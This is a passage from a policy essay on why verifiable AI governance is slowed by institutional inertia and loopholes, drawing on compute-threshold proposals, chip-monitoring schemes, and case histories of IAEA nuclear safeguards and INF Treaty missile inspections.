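# Slow adoption and loopholes as obstacles to verifiable AI governance

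## What the pessimists claim, and the terms needed to test it

AI governance consists of the laws, treaties, standards and company promises that limit how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it depends on checking compliance. If a developer promises to test a model before release, or a government promises to keep certain chips out of certain countries, the promise is of little use to outsiders who cannot check whether it is kept. A *verification mechanism* is a procedure or device that lets one party check whether another is keeping a rule or promise. A *cooperation mechanism* is an arrangement that lets rivals restrain themselves together, such as a reciprocal pledge or a channel for reporting incidents. Between parties who distrust each other, it usually needs a verification mechanism to work. Pessimists expect institutions to adopt both kinds of mechanism too late, and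 expect the details of law, hardware and procedure to leave ways around them.

Suppose two rival states, each home to large AI companies, promise to declare every large training run. (Training is the stage at which computers use a mass of data to adjust a model's internal numbers; running the finished model is inference.) They first have to define "large". The usual measure of a run's size is its total FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. A *compute threshold* is an amount of computation, or a level of chip performance, above which a rule applies. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, proposes that developers report training above 10²² FLOP to inspectors. A chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 manages in training, would take about 290 days to reach that threshold, and a thousand such chips would take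 about seven hours.

Regulators favor training compute as a proxy for capability because they can count chips but have no good way to measure capability directly. MIRI's *Summary* of verification methods describes the proxy as useful but imperfect, and predicts that states will revise what they monitor as better algorithms get more out of the same hardware.

Suppose the first declaration reports four large training runs in the last quarter. Before the other state can rely on that number, it has to know roughly how many suitable chips its rival owns, where they are and what they have been used for. Plan A, a proposed US–China deal that Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends, would require chip factories, buyers and data centres to register and accept inspection, and would put the size of training runs in a public database. An operator could still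 claim that its chips only ran finished models for customers. Most chips that run AI can also train it, so the operator would have to prove this claim, preferably without handing over code or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). There may also be *hidden capacity*, which is computing equipment that could be used to break the agreement but is unknown to those who monitor it.

Without answers, other countries cannot tell an honest declaration from a false one. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* raises two questions about the harder case of a freeze: whether Washington would accept one without being able to confirm that Beijing was honouring it, and whether Beijing would pause while American firms held a lead. A duty to declare is less demanding than a freeze, but a party that declares honestly still gives away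 information and may receive a false declaration in return.

### Where the time goes

Verifiable AI governance must go through five stages before anyone can rely on it: development, political decision, detailed rules, installation, and trust in the results.

Development time depends on the tool. According to MIRI, inspectors could start counting chips, looking for tampering and setting up cameras almost immediately with present technology. Chips that classify their own workloads do not exist yet, and MIRI expects engineers to need years to develop and secure them. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, reached a similar view in December in his survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*. He wrote that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that the newer tools would allow the data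 centres to be switched back on.

The political decision is the stage that gets the most press coverage. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* reported that, as of November, the American and Chinese governments had refused to slow AI through regulation.

Someone then has to write the detailed rules. Leicht and Singer (2026) point out that the companies now calling for slower development have not agreed on what would count as slower. Their discussion for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think-tank, is titled *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* The standard could rest on what models can do, on how computing power is allocated, or on how a company divides its resources between selling existing models and building new ones. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would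 restrict some kinds of AI research, but MIRI concedes that it has no good working definition of which kinds.

Installation means hiring inspectors, fitting equipment and dealing with hardware that predates the rule. Trust comes last and is easy to forget, because an instrument can work for its owner long before a rival believes its readings. For instance, inspectors who monitor a data centre's power draw and network traffic from outside first need sample workloads to learn to recognise innocent use. Leicht and Singer call the science of verification "nascent", with no clear picture yet of what is technically possible.

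The stages overlap, and engineers can start work before politicians decide anything. But a law can also be adopted years before anyone can use it to check a data centre, so any history of a mechanism needs to record both the date it was adopted and the date it began operating.

### Guarantees, assumptions and loopholes

Some mechanisms come with a *formal guarantee*, a claim that holds by law, mathematics or engineering design as long as its stated assumptions hold. For example, engineers might prove that no large undeclared run took place, assuming that the register of chips is complete, every chip's signing key stays secret, the logs omit nothing, the inspected software is the software that ran, and nobody can split a large run into small ones that fall below the threshold. If each of these five assumptions has a 95 per cent chance of holding, and they hold independently, the probability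 that all five hold is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. A more rigorous proof would not raise that figure, because a cheat could still exploit a false assumption, such as an incomplete register.

A *loophole* is a way to defeat a rule's purpose while satisfying its wording or escaping its checks. It can take four forms.

A rule has a *gap in scope* when its definitions leave out conduct that its purpose covers. American export controls restricted shipments of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies used such chips remotely in other countries' data centres. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think-tank, that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power.

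A *gap in coverage* exists when a rule applies to sites, chips or actors that the checks do not reach. Smuggling is a clear example. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports one estimate that smugglers moved over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, although the rules already prohibited this.

A *gap in implementation* exists when a mechanism, as built or operated, does not meet the assumptions of its design. For example, a chip can give evidence of its location by using a private key to sign replies to servers at known locations, which time the replies. This method assumes that the key never leaves the chip, but MIRI notes that current chip security is not designed to protect the key against a well-resourced attacker.

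A *discretionary exception* is a waiver, exit clause or judgement call that lets someone lawfully set a rule aside. OpenAI's safety framework has had one since 2025. The company may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*.

The right repair depends on the kind of loophole. Redrafting can close a gap in scope, and better intelligence or more inspectors can narrow a gap in coverage. Fixing a gap in implementation takes engineers. An exception is usually the hardest to remove, because some party wanted it and may have made it a condition of agreeing.

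### The two claims

Leicht and Singer write that AI capabilities are moving "lightning fast" while most institutions, including governments, move slowly, and they doubt that the US Congress will act in time. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) write in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that AI laboratories can alter global security faster than states and international organisations can design regulations. Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, goes further and suggests that substantive, durable governance of AI may emerge only in response to a crisis, when doing nothing is clearly worse politically than coordinating.

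The claim about loopholes concerns what happens after adoption. In September 2026, an Economist article, which the Hindustan Times carried as *Making AI safer is not impossible*, linked this claim to the one about slow adoption. It considered a proposal to sell every AI training chip with a second system attached to monitor its use. The article argued that the scheme would take time to get running and would then create an incentive to conceal, so enforcing limits on training might be harder than monitoring nuclear stockpiles. Checks could be weak even without concealment because, according to Chatham House, regulators mostly lack the computers and staff to evaluate the leading models themselves and so rely on what developers report or volunteer.

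These are forecasts by informed people, and the evidence behind them is uneven. Chatham House offers the most concrete evidence, comparing the €1 billion that the EU allocated for enforcing its AI Act, and the £100 million over two years that Britain promised its AI Safety Institute, with company spending many times larger. But this comparison doesn't establish what a given check would cost. Oversight can cost much less than what it oversees. For example, MIRI points out that the United States requires two resident government inspectors at each nuclear power plant, and their salaries don't need to match the price of the reactor.

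Either claim can also be true without the other, since a mechanism adopted late may be sound and one adopted promptly may have loopholes. Trying to avoid one problem can worsen the other, because rushed drafting leaves loopholes and checking for them takes time.

### What a year of delay costs

The complaint that institutions are slow is old, but it has more force here because AI changes while the rules are still being drafted. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems, tracks the pace with a "time horizon". This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would need, that a model completes 50 per cent of the time. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) estimates a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version that requires success 80 per cent of the time. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) gives roughly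 four months. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written by Fist, Khan and colleagues for the Institute for Progress, uses slower figures, with AI capabilities doubling every seven months in software development and every five in cybersecurity.

If the doubling time is *T* months, a delay of *D* months multiplies the horizon by 2^(*D*/*T*). A two-year delay multiplies it by 64 if the doubling time is four months, and by about 11 if it is seven months. On the faster trend, if officials drafted a rule for systems that complete hour-long tasks, it would take effect two years later, when systems complete 64-hour tasks.

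The most recent part of the curve is also the least reliable. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the strongest models had reached that range by the spring. The trend may have continued, sped up or slowed since then, and we can't tell which from these measurements. Even at the slower rate, though, models would advance considerably during a two-year delay.

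### Slow or unwilling

*Institutional inertia* is delay that comes from how institutions decide, write rules, build capacity and change habits, as distinct from outright refusal. Writers on AI often fail to distinguish the two. In *FP! Week In Review #43*, Pethokoukis (2026) gives several reasons for doubting government action, including the record of social-media regulation, the Trump administration's inability to manage a major governance effort, AI's large upside and competition with China. The first two are mostly about capacity, while the last two are reasons a capable government might decline to act.

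Chatham House describes both inertia and unwillingness. The inertia lies in understaffed agencies and the UN's consensus procedure. As for unwillingness, it judges that the US has no incentive to constrain its industry by treaty and that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights. The bleakest view is in NIPP (2026), a polemical paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think-tank. It predicts bad faith that a faster bureaucracy would not prevent: the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that AI regulations went unobeyed in China, as Germany did with the Versailles Treaty.

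Money, trained staff, model clauses and working prototypes all shorten delays caused by inertia. Unwillingness ends, if at all, when the parties change their minds about what is good for them. Leicht and Singer think China could reconsider its rejection of a slowdown as its companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. Inertia and unwillingness are hard to tell apart from outside, since a government that dislikes a proposal can leave it in committee. Treaties can also fail for a mixture of reasons. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing verification regime, and War on the Rocks attributes this partly to the technology, because the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or weapons agents, and partly to ordinary disputes over commercial secrets, biodefence and export controls.

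### The optimists' reply

MIRI's technical governance team accepts that the political will is missing, but argues that it can appear quickly once leaders take the danger seriously, and that verification is "more blocked on political will rather than physical impossibility". The sensible course is then to do the slow technical work beforehand, which MIRI argues would make a later regime more secure and less burdensome. Fist and colleagues want the US government to speed up verification technology for agreements between parties who distrust each other. They say that without preparation now, their preferred way of slowing development will be impossible, though they are unsure whether slowing down would do more good than harm.

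AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that verification need not even wait for research. Sceptics say that cheat-proof, privacy-preserving monitoring needs years of development. The article instead proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's laboratories, with read-only access to logs, code and messages. This would cut the development stage to almost nothing but probably lengthen the political one, because the method that is ready soonest also exposes the most secrets. The article argues that states can steal those secrets anyway, but that may not reassure the companies that own them.

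The optimists also deny that checks must be perfect. Suppose a state gains *G* from undetected cheating, loses *P* if caught, and is caught with probability *p*. On average, it loses by cheating when *pP* exceeds (1 − *p*)*G*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *P*). If the penalty is nine times the gain, any chance of detection above one in ten is enough. But the required chance rises with *G*, and a government that expects lasting supremacy from winning the AI race will cheat even when it is likely to be caught. Leicht and Singer warn that a single major developer's defection would leave almost as much risk as before. In response, MIRI would raise *P* with sanctions that escalate as far as destroying AI infrastructure, and would add deterrence by denial, which means making the forbidden project unlikely to succeed.

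Whether denial works depends on how many chips a violator can hide. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, published in Mint, concedes that a cheat who trains a small model on one computer may never be caught. But it says that going significantly beyond today's leading models would take hundreds of thousands of chips running for months or years, and that the owner would have to disguise the whole fleet as something else. MIRI's own guess is that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring. At the low end of that range, denial looks secure. At the high end, there would be about as many hidden chips as a serious violator needs, although chips scattered among many owners would first have to be combined into one fleet, and they wear out. The high end is plausible, given the estimate that 450,000 chips were smuggled past American export controls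 in two years. Much of the optimists' case therefore depends on how well inspectors can find undeclared equipment.

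## Nuclear safeguards: Iraq's undeclared programme and the slow repair

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) took effect in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states and obliges every other member to forgo such weapons and accept checks, known as safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna. The IAEA can't punish anyone itself. Its 35-member Board of Governors can report a violator to the UN Security Council, which can then impose sanctions or authorise force (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*).

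Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the state first gives the IAEA an inventory of all its nuclear material, and then reports every change. Inspectors check the books against the stock, plant by plant, by calculating the "material unaccounted for":

MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

If a plutonium store opens the year with 100 kg, receives 20 kg, ships 15 kg and measures 104.8 kg at the end, its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 0.2 kg. No measurement is exact, so only a large MUF needs explaining. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, and leave seals and cameras so that they needn't measure everything again next time. They worry most about the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for a first bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kg, and for highly enriched uranium it is enough to contain 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains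 a chain reaction.

The equation leaves out any material the state never declared, so the MUF at every declared plant can be zero while an undeclared plant operates nearby.

### How Iraq passed

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and its safeguards agreement took effect in 1972. It declared its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, along with their fuel. Inspectors visited the agreed points in the agreed buildings about twice a year and found the fuel where it should be.

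Meanwhile, Iraq processed undeclared uranium and fed it into electromagnetic separators, large machines that use magnets to bend a beam of uranium ions so that the lighter and heavier isotopes land in different places. The Manhattan Project had used the method in the 1940s and most experts thought it obsolete, so few people were looking for it. Iraq developed the machines in buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors had no routine right to enter, then began installing them at Tarmiya, a site the IAEA had never visited. Western intelligence services also missed most of this.

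Inspections imposed after Iraq lost the Gulf War, rather than safeguards, exposed the programme. In April 1991 the Security Council's ceasefire terms gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. That June they photographed a convoy of lorries carrying separator parts while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the enrichment work in July, when it had produced only small amounts of enriched uranium.

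This was mainly a gap in coverage. Iraq's agreement applied to all its nuclear material, so hiding some of it broke the rules, but inspectors checked only what Iraq had declared. An IAEA resolution distinguishes between the "correctness and completeness" of a state's declarations, and before 1991 inspectors concentrated on correctness. The rules also had a smaller gap in scope. A separator with no uranium in it was not nuclear material, and under the usual arrangements a state had to submit the design of a new plant only 180 days before uranium arrived, so Iraq could lawfully have built most of an enrichment plant without telling anyone.

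After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also started a crash project to extract enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb from its declared reactor fuel, hoping to finish between inspections. The Gulf War interrupted the project, and the IAEA learned of it only in 1995. Material accounting might have detected the diversion, but possibly too late to prevent a bomb.

### The repair

Some of the repair needed no new treaty. In February 1992 the IAEA's Board of Governors confirmed that the agency could demand access to undeclared places and could act on information from other governments. The Board also asked states to submit designs as soon as they decided to build a plant, a rule known as modified Code 3.1.

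In 1993 the IAEA's staff began a wider review, called Programme 93+2 because they meant to finish it in two years. By 1995 they had a list of measures that the existing agreements already permitted, such as studying satellite images and wiping surfaces in declared plants for particles of uranium or plutonium. Other measures required states to grant new rights, and negotiating these took until May 1997, when the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol. Each state that adopts it signs its own version with the IAEA.

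The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021) describes the protocol's purpose as providing assurance about both declared and possible undeclared activities. The protocol does this partly by making a secret programme harder to supply. A state has to report its uranium mines, its research on the nuclear fuel cycle, even without nuclear material, and its manufacture and export of specialised equipment. It also has to describe every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can then ask for "complementary access" to any of those buildings at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site. They can also ask to take samples elsewhere, although the state may shield commercial or military secrets and can sometimes offer a nearby location instead.

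These rights would have let inspectors into the neighbouring buildings at Tuwaitha. Inspecting Tarmiya would have been harder, because the IAEA would first have needed a reason to look there.

Analysts now search for such reasons systematically. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes how they list every route by which a state could obtain material for a bomb, including routes through undeclared plants. They estimate how long each route would take, using a model of an undeclared facility that experts from member states helped to define. A route of two years or less counts as near-term, and the IAEA devotes more inspections, satellite imagery and analysis to shorter routes involving more sensitive material. This work has also been slow. The IAEA started to standardise the method in 2019, finished in 2023, and had applied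 the standardised method to 45 states by June 2025.

### Twenty-nine years of uptake

The following totals show how many states' additional protocols took effect each year, based on the dates in the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024).

| Year | New | Total | Year | New | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 1 | 1 | 2011 | 10 | 112 |
| 1998 | 4 | 5 | 2012 | 5 | 117 |
| 1999 | 3 | 8 | 2013 | 3 | 120 |
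| 2000 | 3 | 11 | 2014 | 2 | 122 |
| 2001 | 5 | 16 | 2015 | 3 | 125 |
| 2002 | 3 | 19 | 2016 | 2 | 127 |
| 2003 | 9 | 28 | 2017 | 4 | 131 |
| 2004 | 23 | 51 | 2018 | 2 | 133 |
| 2005 | 8 | 59 | 2019 | 2 | 135 |
| 2006 | 8 | 67 | 2020 | 1 | 136 |
| 2007 | 11 | 78 | 2021 | 2 | 138 |
| 2008 | 5 | 83 | 2022 | 2 | 140 |
| 2009 | 8 | 91 | 2023 | 2 | 142 |
| 2010 | 11 | 102 | 2024 | 1 | 143 |

These figures somewhat understate early adoption. Thirteen countries that joined the EU after 2003 appear under the date they switched to the EU's joint protocol, though most had already applied their own. Britain appears under 2020 because it needed a new protocol after leaving the EU. Even so, it took about a decade to reach half of today's total.

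By 30 June 2025 the IAEA counted 144 states with a protocol in force, out of 191 with safeguards agreements. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) welcomes two more, Guinea and Somalia, which would make 146.

Many of the delays came after governments had signed the protocol. New Zealand signed its protocol and brought it into force on the same day in September 1998. Fourteen EU states signed two days earlier, but their protocols took effect together on 30 April 2004, which accounts for most of that year's jump. The United States signed in June 1998 and took until January 2009 to bring its protocol into force. Thailand took twelve years. Iraq, whose programme had prompted the reform, signed in 2008 and brought its protocol into force in 2012. These delays look like inertia, since the states had no evident wish to block the protocol and several had to pass new laws before private companies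 could report to the IAEA or admit its inspectors.

The cases of Belarus, Malaysia and Tunisia are less clear. They signed in 2005 and still had no protocol in force at the end of 2024. A government can sign to please its trading partners and then do nothing to bring the protocol into force.

Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Syria are not on the IAEA's list at all, so none of them had even a text approved by the Board. Their reasons differ:

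- Brazil opposes turning a voluntary measure into the standard, as Hiroshima for Peace reports. It also has centrifuge designs to protect and a nuclear-powered submarine under development, and it argues that the weapon states should disarm before others take on new duties.
- Argentina has kept in step with Brazil. The two have inspected each other through a joint agency since 1991, and they present this as a substitute.
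- Egypt has long refused further obligations while Israel stays outside the NPT.
- Saudi Arabia links its nuclear choices to Iran's. Its crown prince said in 2018 that it would build a bomb if Iran did.
- Syria stopped cooperating on the main questions after Israel destroyed a building in 2007 that the IAEA later judged very likely to have been an undeclared reactor.

More IAEA staff would not change these governments' positions. Egypt, for example, would still object to the protocol even if it were free and quick to implement.

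A smaller repair has been just as slow. States with very little nuclear material could sign a "small quantities protocol", which originally suspended most reporting and inspection. In 2005 the Board decided that this left too much unchecked and revised the text. Twenty years later, 13 states still had the original version, and the IAEA no longer draws conclusions about whether they comply. Saudi Arabia gave up its original version only in the year to June 2025.

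### North Korea, and a power that almost nobody uses

Defenders of safeguards usually point to North Korea. It joined the NPT in 1985 but brought its safeguards agreement into force only in April 1992, nearly five years after the treaty's deadline. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990.

Inspectors wiped equipment at North Korea's Yongbyon complex and dated the plutonium they found. One isotope, plutonium-241, has a half-life of about 14.3 years and decays into americium-241. Separating plutonium chemically removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows when the separation took place. After *t* years, the ratio of new americium to remaining plutonium-241 is 2^(*t*/14.3) − 1, or about 5 per cent after one year and 16 per cent after three. The samples had different ratios, which indicated that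 North Korea had separated plutonium on several occasions between 1989 and 1991. Its declaration was false, and the IAEA found this out within months, five years before the Additional Protocol existed.

This success shows that inspectors can do more than confirm what a state tells them. However, they were testing a declared plant, which was much easier than finding Tarmiya.

The next step was a special inspection, which the standard safeguards agreement had allowed since 1971. If the IAEA considers a state's information inadequate, it can ask to visit places beyond the routine ones. American satellite images showed two sites at Yongbyon that appeared to hold nuclear waste, which could have revealed how much plutonium North Korea had made. The IAEA requested access in February 1993. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT. It suspended that decision, but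 left the IAEA in 1994. According to an IAEA document, North Korea claimed that it no longer had to let inspectors work, although the agency considered the agreement still binding. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

The public record shows only one other special inspection to examine undeclared activity. Romania asked for it in 1992, after its revolution, to settle questions about the previous regime's plutonium work. The IAEA never requested one in Syria, even though Syria refused for years to let inspectors return to the bombed site or visit others linked to it.

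The most likely reason is political. Requesting a special inspection amounts to accusing a government of cheating, usually based on another government's intelligence. If the state refuses, the IAEA has to take the matter to the Security Council, which may do nothing. The standard agreement also provides for the extra access "in agreement with the State", so inspectors need the state's consent. The longer the IAEA went without requesting an inspection, the more hostile a new request probably looked.

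The power may still be useful even though it is rarely used, because a state may allow a quiet visit to avoid a formal demand. Iran voluntarily let inspectors see parts of its Parchin military complex in 2005. But the IAEA never used its right to demand access to undeclared places in Iraq before 1991, because it had no information to justify a request. Complementary access under the Additional Protocol is easier to use because inspectors can request it routinely, without first alleging a breach.

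### Iran adopts the protocol twice and drops it twice

Iran has had a comprehensive safeguards agreement since 1974. In 2002 an exiled opposition group exposed secret nuclear work there. As in Iraq, the first public disclosure came from outside the inspection system. The IAEA (2025) reports that Iran signed the Additional Protocol in December 2003 and applied it voluntarily. Iran never ratified the protocol, and stopped applying it in early 2006, when the IAEA's Board referred the country to the Security Council.

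Iran resumed applying the protocol provisionally on 16 January 2016 under the 2015 nuclear deal, in which it accepted limits and monitoring in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, and Wasil and colleagues note that Iran at first kept complying. Iran's parliament then ordered the government to stop applying the protocol, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation recounts, and access under it ended on 23 February 2021, after just over five years.

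Provisional application was a discretionary exception that let Iran take on the Additional Protocol's duties without ratifying it, which also made them easy to drop. Iran's comprehensive safeguards agreement has no such option, and the European Union insists that Iran cannot suspend it "under any circumstances".

After February 2021, inspectors could still count Iran's declared uranium, but they lost their extra access to other places. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, negotiated a temporary arrangement to keep monitoring equipment running. That November, he warned that repeated extensions were making it harder to restore "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record of what Iran had and where (IAEA, 2021). Inspectors may never be able to fill a gap in such a record.

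In May 2025, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) found that Iran had no credible explanation for traces of undeclared nuclear work at three places. The agency linked these to an organised programme that had run until the early 2000s. On 12 June, the IAEA's Board declared Iran in non-compliance (IAEA, 2026). Israel attacked Iran the next day, the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and the IAEA stopped its inspections.

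The most sensitive sites have stayed closed to inspectors since. In June 2026 four Western governments pointed out that for a year nobody had verified some 440 kg of uranium that Iran had enriched to 60 per cent (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026). Weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90 per cent. In September the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant that month but had no access to other facilities.

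Shafaq News' *Tehran conditions IAEA inspections on new protocol* reports that Iran's atomic energy chief, Mohammad Eslami, demands agreed procedures for inspecting sites that have come under military attack. He accuses Israel and the United States of wanting inspections in order to learn what their bombs achieved. The article also says that undamaged sites remained accessible, which is hard to reconcile with the IAEA's account. In November Iran told the agency that inspections could not resume under threat of further American strikes. The IAEA accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation, but wants Iran to start with small technical steps.

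Suspending the protocol caused only part of this. The suspension had left the ordinary counting of declared material in place, and the bombing and Iran's later refusals ended that too. The loss from 2021 was narrower, and an enrichment plant near Isfahan illustrates the kind of gap it left. Iran told the IAEA about the plant shortly before the June 2025 war. As of November 2026, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*, the agency had never inspected it and did not know exactly where it was or whether it held nuclear material. Modified Code 3.1, the rule that the Board introduced after Iraq, would have required Iran to provide the design when it decided to build, but Iran had also stopped applying that rule.

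Satellites can only partly replace inspections. Fakti.bg's *IAEA*, a Bulgarian news report, quotes Grossi telling the Security Council that his agency had seen no rebuilding at the damaged sites. He added that this was no substitute for going inside, and that he could not determine where the uranium was.

### What the repaired system reaches

Outside Iran, the safeguards system covers most of the nuclear activity that matters. Of the thirty or so countries that operate nuclear power reactors, only Argentina, Belarus, Brazil, Iran and Pakistan have no Additional Protocol in force. Pakistan never joined the NPT, but the other four have comprehensive safeguards agreements. Most of the remaining states without the protocol have little or no nuclear industry. Inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days at nuclear sites and other locations in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

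The IAEA's strongest finding about a state is the "broader conclusion" that all its nuclear material remains in peaceful use, with no sign of anything undeclared. The European Union reports that 75 states received this conclusion for 2025. The IAEA was still evaluating another 63 states that have both agreements in force. Bringing a protocol into force therefore doesn't provide immediate assurance, because the agency first has to build a picture of the whole country.

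The broader conclusion relies partly on finding no sign of a secret plant, which is weaker evidence than counting fuel rods. How much weaker depends on how likely inspectors would have been to notice such a plant. Anyone looking for hidden AI chip capacity would face the same problem, and would not have radioactive particles to detect.

The pessimists are right that the repair was slow, though much of the delay came from reluctance that a faster bureaucracy would not have removed. Their claim about loopholes fits Iraq well but North Korea poorly, because in North Korea the check worked and the failure came when other governments had to act on the result.

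The NPT opened for signature in 1968, the IAEA approved its standard comprehensive safeguards agreement in 1971, and Iraq's agreement took effect in 1972. Nineteen years later, in 1991, it came to light that routine inspections did not reach undeclared material and sites. Work on the full repair began in 1993, and the IAEA Board adopted the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997, about six years after the discovery. The protocol first took effect in Australia that December. As of June 2025, thirty-four years after the discovery, 47 states with safeguards agreements had still not brought it into force.

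## Missile and warhead inspection: one system adopted in months, another never

Some verification mechanisms come into use much sooner than the Additional Protocol did. American and Soviet inspectors began visiting each other's missile bases in July 1988, less than seven months after their leaders signed a treaty that allowed it. Engineers have worked since the 1990s on instruments for inspecting the nuclear warheads that missiles carry, but no treaty has ever used one to confirm that a warhead is real. The same two governments were involved in much of both efforts, so comparing the efforts can help show what speeds adoption up or holds it back.

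### Missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* traces the treaty to 1979, when NATO agreed to accept new American missiles in Europe and to support talks on limiting them. Talks from 1980 to 1983 failed, and a second round began in 1985. On 28 February 1987, the Soviet Union offered a separate deal on these missiles. Four days later, according to *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987), the United States presented a draft with a comprehensive verification regime, and by July the Soviet side had accepted on-site inspection in principle. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty on 8 December, and it took effect on 1 June 1988.

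The treaty therefore came together quickly only once both leaders wanted it. Counted from 1979, it took eight years. Some of the technical work also began before the agreement. In late 1983, just after the first talks broke down, the Pentagon asked Sandia National Laboratories to study factory-gate monitoring.

Each side gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bases. In *baseline inspections*, teams visited the listed sites and counted what was there. According to a Soviet officer's tally, cited in the official history of the American inspectors (Federation of American Scientists), American teams carried out 108 inspections in the first six weeks and Soviet teams checked 26 of the 31 sites open to them. Inspectors then watched the other side burn, crush or blow up its missiles. Lajoie, who ran the American inspection agency, recalls in *The INF Treaty* leading one such team to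 the Kapustin Yar test range in August 1988. By June 1989, the agency had carried out 245 missions to the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, and Soviet inspectors had carried out 97 in the other direction (Los Angeles Times, 1989). The two sides eliminated 2,692 missiles in all, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*.

Destroying old missiles would have achieved little if a factory could secretly replace them, so each side could also station up to 30 inspectors outside one plant in the other's country for up to 13 years. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the inspectors watched the gates day and night and patrolled the fence but could not go inside. The Soviet team lived near a plant at Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II, and the American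 team went to Votkinsk, a closed city in the Urals.

The Votkinsk plant was harder to inspect because it had made the banned SS-20 and still made the permitted SS-25, a longer-range missile with a very similar first stage. Both left the factory in canisters of similar size and weight. The SS-25's second stage was 3.07 metres long, compared with 2.87 metres for the SS-20, so negotiators agreed that the Americans could X-ray the canisters to measure what was inside. The Americans could also open eight canisters a year, chosen at random.

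Opening eight canisters was more likely to catch mass production than a single violation. If 80 canisters leave in a year and ten contain banned missiles, eight random openings have about a 33 per cent chance of missing all ten. If only one contains a banned missile, the chance of missing it is 90 per cent. An X-ray machine could check every canister.

### The X-ray machine at Votkinsk

The machine, called CargoScan, arrived late. In June 1989, a year into the treaty, Soviet engineers still had to finish the buildings for the machine, and Soviet officials still had to approve its technical documents. The two governments signed a memorandum on monitoring equipment that December, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and the Americans declared the machine ready in February 1990. Soviet officials then objected to its safety procedures, its operating rules and its storage of images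 on magnetic tape. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990) reported that their underlying worry was that the machine would photograph more of the missile than the measurements required.

On 1 March the American commander asked to scan a railcar, and the Soviets refused. The railcar sat under American watch for eight days. On 9 March plant officials moved it and two others out without scanning them. The Americans looked inside the first canister and checked the other two railcars by hand. James Baker, the US secretary of state, protested to his Soviet counterpart. Experts from both countries then spent five days at the plant and agreed on technical and procedural changes that kept the scanner effective. It was scanning railcars by the end of the month, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

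This was a gap in implementation. American inspectors had been at the gates since July 1988, but for nearly 21 months they lacked the instrument that was supposed to check every missile. Most of that time went on construction, testing and paperwork, and only about a month on the final dispute. The delay did limited damage because the inspectors could still measure railcars by hand and open canisters.

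### What the inspectors could not see

In March 1990, the month of the Votkinsk dispute, it emerged that East Germany secretly held 24 Soviet-made SS-23 missiles, a type the treaty banned. The Soviet Union replied that it had handed them over before the treaty took effect. If that was true, neither government had broken the treaty, since East Germany was not a party and the Soviet Union no longer owned the missiles. The gap would then have been in what the treaty covered, and more inspectors at Soviet bases would not have closed it.

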